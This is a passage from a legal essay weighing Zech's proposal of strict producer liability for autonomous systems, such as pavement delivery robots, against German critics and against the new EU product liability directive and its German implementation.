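Zech's main opponents would keep the producer's liability tied to a defect and change only the rules of proof, so that a defect is easier to establish. *Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2023), by the German state justice ministers' working group „Digitaler Neustart“ ("digital restart"), sets out this case at length. EU legislators have since taken much the same approach, and Germany's new product liability act is due to apply from 9 December 2026.

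### What counts as a defect

Zech's objection starts from how courts judge a product's design. They mostly ask whether the producer could have chosen a safer design at reasonable cost, given what people knew at the time, which is nearly the same question they ask in a negligence claim.

The robot with the €20 sensor still causes €40 of harm a day because nobody has found the €5 device. It is as safe as anyone knows how to make it, so a court would probably find no defect, and passers-by would bear the €40. Making defects easier to prove does not help them if there is no defect. If a court does find one, the producer can still plead development risk, a defence that protects it from liability for the unknown dangers that Zech most wants firms to take into account.

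The objection is less convincing for manufacturing defects. If one robot leaves the factory with a loose wheel, the producer is liable even if its quality control was faultless. But every copy of a program is the same, so the mistakes that matter in AI usually lie in the design or the training and affect every robot. Courts could also set the standard of safety very high. If people may expect a pavement robot never to knock them over, every such accident means the robot was defective, and the development-risk defence would be the main difference left between product liability and strict liability.

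Zech accepts that learning systems can be defective. His example in the Jurists' Conference opinion is a system whose producer puts no limits on what it can learn once in use. A networked product that attackers can easily enter is also defective. But the injured person must prove that the defect already existed when the product went on the market. If the system has kept learning since then, she can hardly tell whether the fault came from the producer's training or from what the system learned in use. Zech concedes that a presumption of defect would help her, but he thinks courts take a long time to settle such rules and that victims would still bear part of the risk.

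### The 2022 Jurists' Conference

The 73rd Jurists' Conference debated the question in Bonn in September 2022. The speakers were Renata Jungo Brüngger, a board member at Mercedes-Benz; Ina Ebert, a liability specialist at the reinsurer Munich Re; and Thomas Riehm, a law professor in Passau.

The civil law section largely agreed with Zech. According to the working group's account of the resolutions, it called for strict liability for producers of autonomous systems, whether or not the product has a defect. It wanted separate rules for each sector that reflect how autonomous and how risky the systems are. Operators would be strictly liable on the model of section 7 of the Road Traffic Act if their systems were about as dangerous as cars or aircraft. Here the section went further than Zech by including consumers. It also wanted the law to presume, for all digital systems, that the operator was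 at fault unless the operator showed otherwise.

The section supported both strict liability and easier proof. Koster (2022) reported in the journal *Betriebs-Berater* that it urged courts to presume a defect once an autonomous system has caused harm, and to let the producer rebut that presumption. It also asked the EU to extend product liability to software and, for digital products, to development risks. Gerhard Wagner, who chaired the section, called the results astonishingly progressive by the conference's standards. The resolutions are not binding. The conference published no reasons for them, so they show that Zech's proposal had support among lawyers but add nothing to his argument.

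### The case against strict liability

Digitaler Neustart rejected a general strict liability for autonomous systems in 2019 and kept that position when it looked at the question again after the conference.

Its main argument is that strict liability solves the wrong problem. German doctrine reserves strict liability for special dangers, which the group measures by how likely and how serious the harm is. Opacity, learning and networking mainly make it harder to find out afterwards what went wrong, which the group would address through the rules of proof. It adds that autonomous systems can even reduce danger if they make fewer or less serious mistakes than people.

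This is a good argument against the broad definition in Zech's opinion, which covers learning or networked digital systems that directly control hardware, and so would include a networked vacuum cleaner. The argument is weaker against his reading of the Genetic Engineering Act, under which an activity can count as specially dangerous because nobody knows how big the danger is. A test based on likelihood and severity is of little use in that situation.

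Because few self-learning systems were ready for the market in 2019, the group left open whether its conclusion held for them, although it considered them more likely to cause harm. By 2023 it had extended the conclusion to them, reasoning that they too can be defective. But that shows only that product liability covers some of the accidents they cause, and it doesn't address accidents in which the system has no defect.

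The working group also denies that the producer creates the danger. It argues that the operator decides whether, where and how often the robot runs, and earns money from it every day, while the producer earns only once, from the sale. A producer that had to pay for every accident could not calculate the cost in advance and might keep the product off the market. Zech's test of risk control instead supports producer liability, since only the producer can redesign the robot. Both firms do have some control over the risk, which is a reason to make both liable, as Zech would if the operator is a professional. The argument about earnings is also weaker where a producer sells continuing software support. The group acknowledges this in a footnote, but would only make the producer's liability for defects last longer.

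It calls strict liability for producers a foreign body in German law, because no existing statute makes producers pay for harm caused by a product without a defect, not even an aircraft, train or medicine. That is true, but the Medicines Act already makes manufacturers pay for harmful effects that nobody could have foreseen, so Zech's proposal is a smaller step than "foreign body" suggests.

The group is less firm about operators. It agrees that they control the danger, and it conceded in 2019 that a victim may be unable to identify a breach of duty when a machine acts by itself. But it sees no AI system that currently needs a new rule. Keepers of self-driving cars and autonomous drones are already strictly liable, and doctors must inform patients before using autonomous medical devices on them. The group takes the blank annex in the European Parliament's draft as a sign that nobody else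 has found a system that needs a new rule either.

Delivery robots seem to be a case for strict liability. The group does not object to using it to protect bystanders in public spaces, provided the machine is dangerous enough. It criticised an earlier version of the Parliament's list for including the far too vague term "autonomous robots", but a statute could specify pavement delivery robots. Whether they are dangerous enough depends on accident figures, not legal doctrine.

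A working group at the 2023 Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag, a congress on traffic law, would consider replacing the keeper's liability for car accidents with the producer's only in the distant future, once self-driving cars cause very few accidents. Even then, it said, victims should not find it harder to claim than they do now against the keeper. Claiming is already harder for a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot than for one hit by a car.

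### Wagner's restraint, and a criticism from the other side

Wagner supplied some of Zech's economic arguments, but he is more cautious about legislation. Digitaler Neustart reports that he agrees strict liability can influence how much of a risky activity people carry out. He also thinks that whether a system is high-risk should depend only on the likelihood and severity of harm, not on its autonomy. He criticised the European Parliament's draft partly because its backend operators would often be producers, whom the product liability directive already covers. Yet he does not defend the old rules, and has considered either strict liability for producers or a reversed burden of proof. The working group accepts making proof easier but rules out strict liability for producers.

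Gunther Teubner and Anna Beckers argue that strict liability treats autonomous software as a dangerous object, like a boiler that might burst, when the new risk is that the software makes wrong decisions. They would hold the firm that uses the software liable for those decisions, roughly as an employer is liable for an employee's conduct. Their approach conflicts with Zech's premise that AI systems are tools.

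On Teubner and Beckers's approach, strict liability is too broad when a robot swerves to avoid a child and dents a parked bicycle. The robot made the right decision, but the bicycle's owner would still have a claim. Strict liability is also too narrow because it usually covers only injuries and property damage, which excludes a person who only loses money when purchasing software makes a bad decision.

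Teubner and Beckers' approach would suit financial loss better than Zech's, because it separates bad decisions from the ordinary losses of competition. But a court would have to say what a good decision would have been, and Zech doubts that judges know enough about new technology to set such standards. Zech's rule is easier to apply to physical accidents. For networks of machines in which nobody can trace the decision, Teubner and Beckers favour a collective fund, which resembles Zech's accident insurance.

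### What the law has done

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives, one to reform product liability and the other, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring fault-based claims. The AI Liability Directive would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a breach of duty caused what the AI system did. It would not have introduced strict liability. Zech's chair at Humboldt University wrote in a notice that the two proposals "may lead to a far-reaching reshaping of liability law".

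Only the product liability reform was adopted. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew the proposal later that year. People injured by a robot whose operator took care therefore get no new help in claiming against that operator.

The new product liability directive (2024/2853) replaces the 1985 rules. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product however the supplier delivers it. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. Importers can be liable alongside the manufacturer, as can online platforms under certain conditions.

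Several of the reforms respond to the problems Zech described. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they assess its safety. The preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. Manufacturers are also liable for defects that arise after the sale if those defects come from updates or other software under the manufacturer's control. This reduces the difficulty of proving that a defect existed from the start.

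The injured person must still prove the defect, her loss and the link between them, but she gets help. Once she has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect in any of these cases:

- The manufacturer does not disclose the evidence.
- The product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm.
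- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the technology's complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely, and the court then presumes it. The same applies to causation. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

Digitaler Neustart welcomed easier proof in principle but feared that applying the Commission's draft rules to every product would hold back innovation. It wanted them only for products whose complexity or use of AI makes causation hard to prove.

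The directive keeps the development-risk defence, contrary to the Jurists' Conference's recommendation. However, a manufacturer that retains control of a product after the sale must take account of new scientific knowledge for as long as it has that control. Member states may also remove the defence for specific categories of products if the public interest justifies it.

The directive no longer allows caps on liability. The old German act limited a producer's liability for injuries from the same defect to €85 million. The industry federation BDI complained in its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, 2026) that removing the limits would tilt a balanced system against industry. Zech's strict liability would have a cap, so in this respect the new product liability rules are tougher on producers than his proposal.

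The German government's bill to put the directive into national law was the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026). Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced the Bundestag's vote on the bill for 8 October. The Bundestag passed the act, and it will apply from 9 December, as Nicolas (2026) explains in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the bill, adds that the old act continues to govern products marketed before that date. For some years, two identical robots may therefore fall under different rules, depending on when each was marketed.

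### The delivery robot under the new rules

Suppose the robot that broke the pedestrian's wrist went on the market after the change. She sues the manufacturer and asks the court to order it to release the robot's sensor logs and test records. If the manufacturer refuses to comply, the court presumes a defect.

If it complies, she can argue that a robot that hits someone on an ordinary pavement has obviously malfunctioned. The manufacturer will answer that narrow gaps are hard to judge and that even a good robot sometimes misjudges them. The directive does not specify whether the court should compare the robot with a careful person, an average robot or the safest one on sale, and that choice may decide the case.

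The table shows how the result depends on why the robot hit her.

| Cause of the accident | New product liability rules | Zech's strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer could reasonably have used a safer design | Manufacturer pays, without a cap | Manufacturer pays, up to a cap |
| Nobody can explain what the robot did | Manufacturer pays if the court presumes a defect and the manufacturer cannot rebut it | Manufacturer pays, up to a cap |
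| The robot had a defect that science could not yet detect | Manufacturer can escape liability | Manufacturer pays, up to a cap |
| The robot was as safe as people could expect, but still misjudged the gap | Manufacturer does not pay | Manufacturer pays, up to a cap |

Zech's rule clearly changes the result when science could not detect the defect or there was none. How much it changes the result after an unexplained accident depends on what courts accept as a rebuttal of the presumption. If the manufacturer has to explain the robot's behaviour, makers of opaque systems will nearly always pay, and the presumption will work much like strict liability. If good test records are enough, the court will again be judging how careful the manufacturer was.

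The cap need not leave the pedestrian worse off when there is a defect, because she could claim under both sets of rules and recover her losses above the cap through product liability.

Claims over bad map data might now be easier. If the robot cannot navigate without a live map service, and the manufacturer built that service into it, the service counts as a component. The victim can then claim against the manufacturer and, if the service itself was defective, against its supplier. Zech had left the supplier's position open. The directive resolves this for defective services, but it doesn't help the victim if nobody can tell which of many connected services sent the bad data.

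The parcel company still owes nothing, because the directive does not regulate operators as such. Zech's narrower wording would not reach it either.

Zech wanted to write strict liability for producers into the product liability rules. Germany cannot do that alone, because the directive forbids member states to adopt stricter rules on defective products. It does allow liability on grounds other than a defect, and its preamble gives strict liability for genetically modified organisms as an example. A separate German statute for specified kinds of robots could probably use that exception, though a producer might argue that it was product liability under another name. Removing the development-risk defence for those robots would be legally safer, since the directive expressly allows it for specific categories of products. Producers would then be liable for defects nobody could have discovered,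 but a pedestrian injured by a robot with no defect would still have to bear the cost herself.
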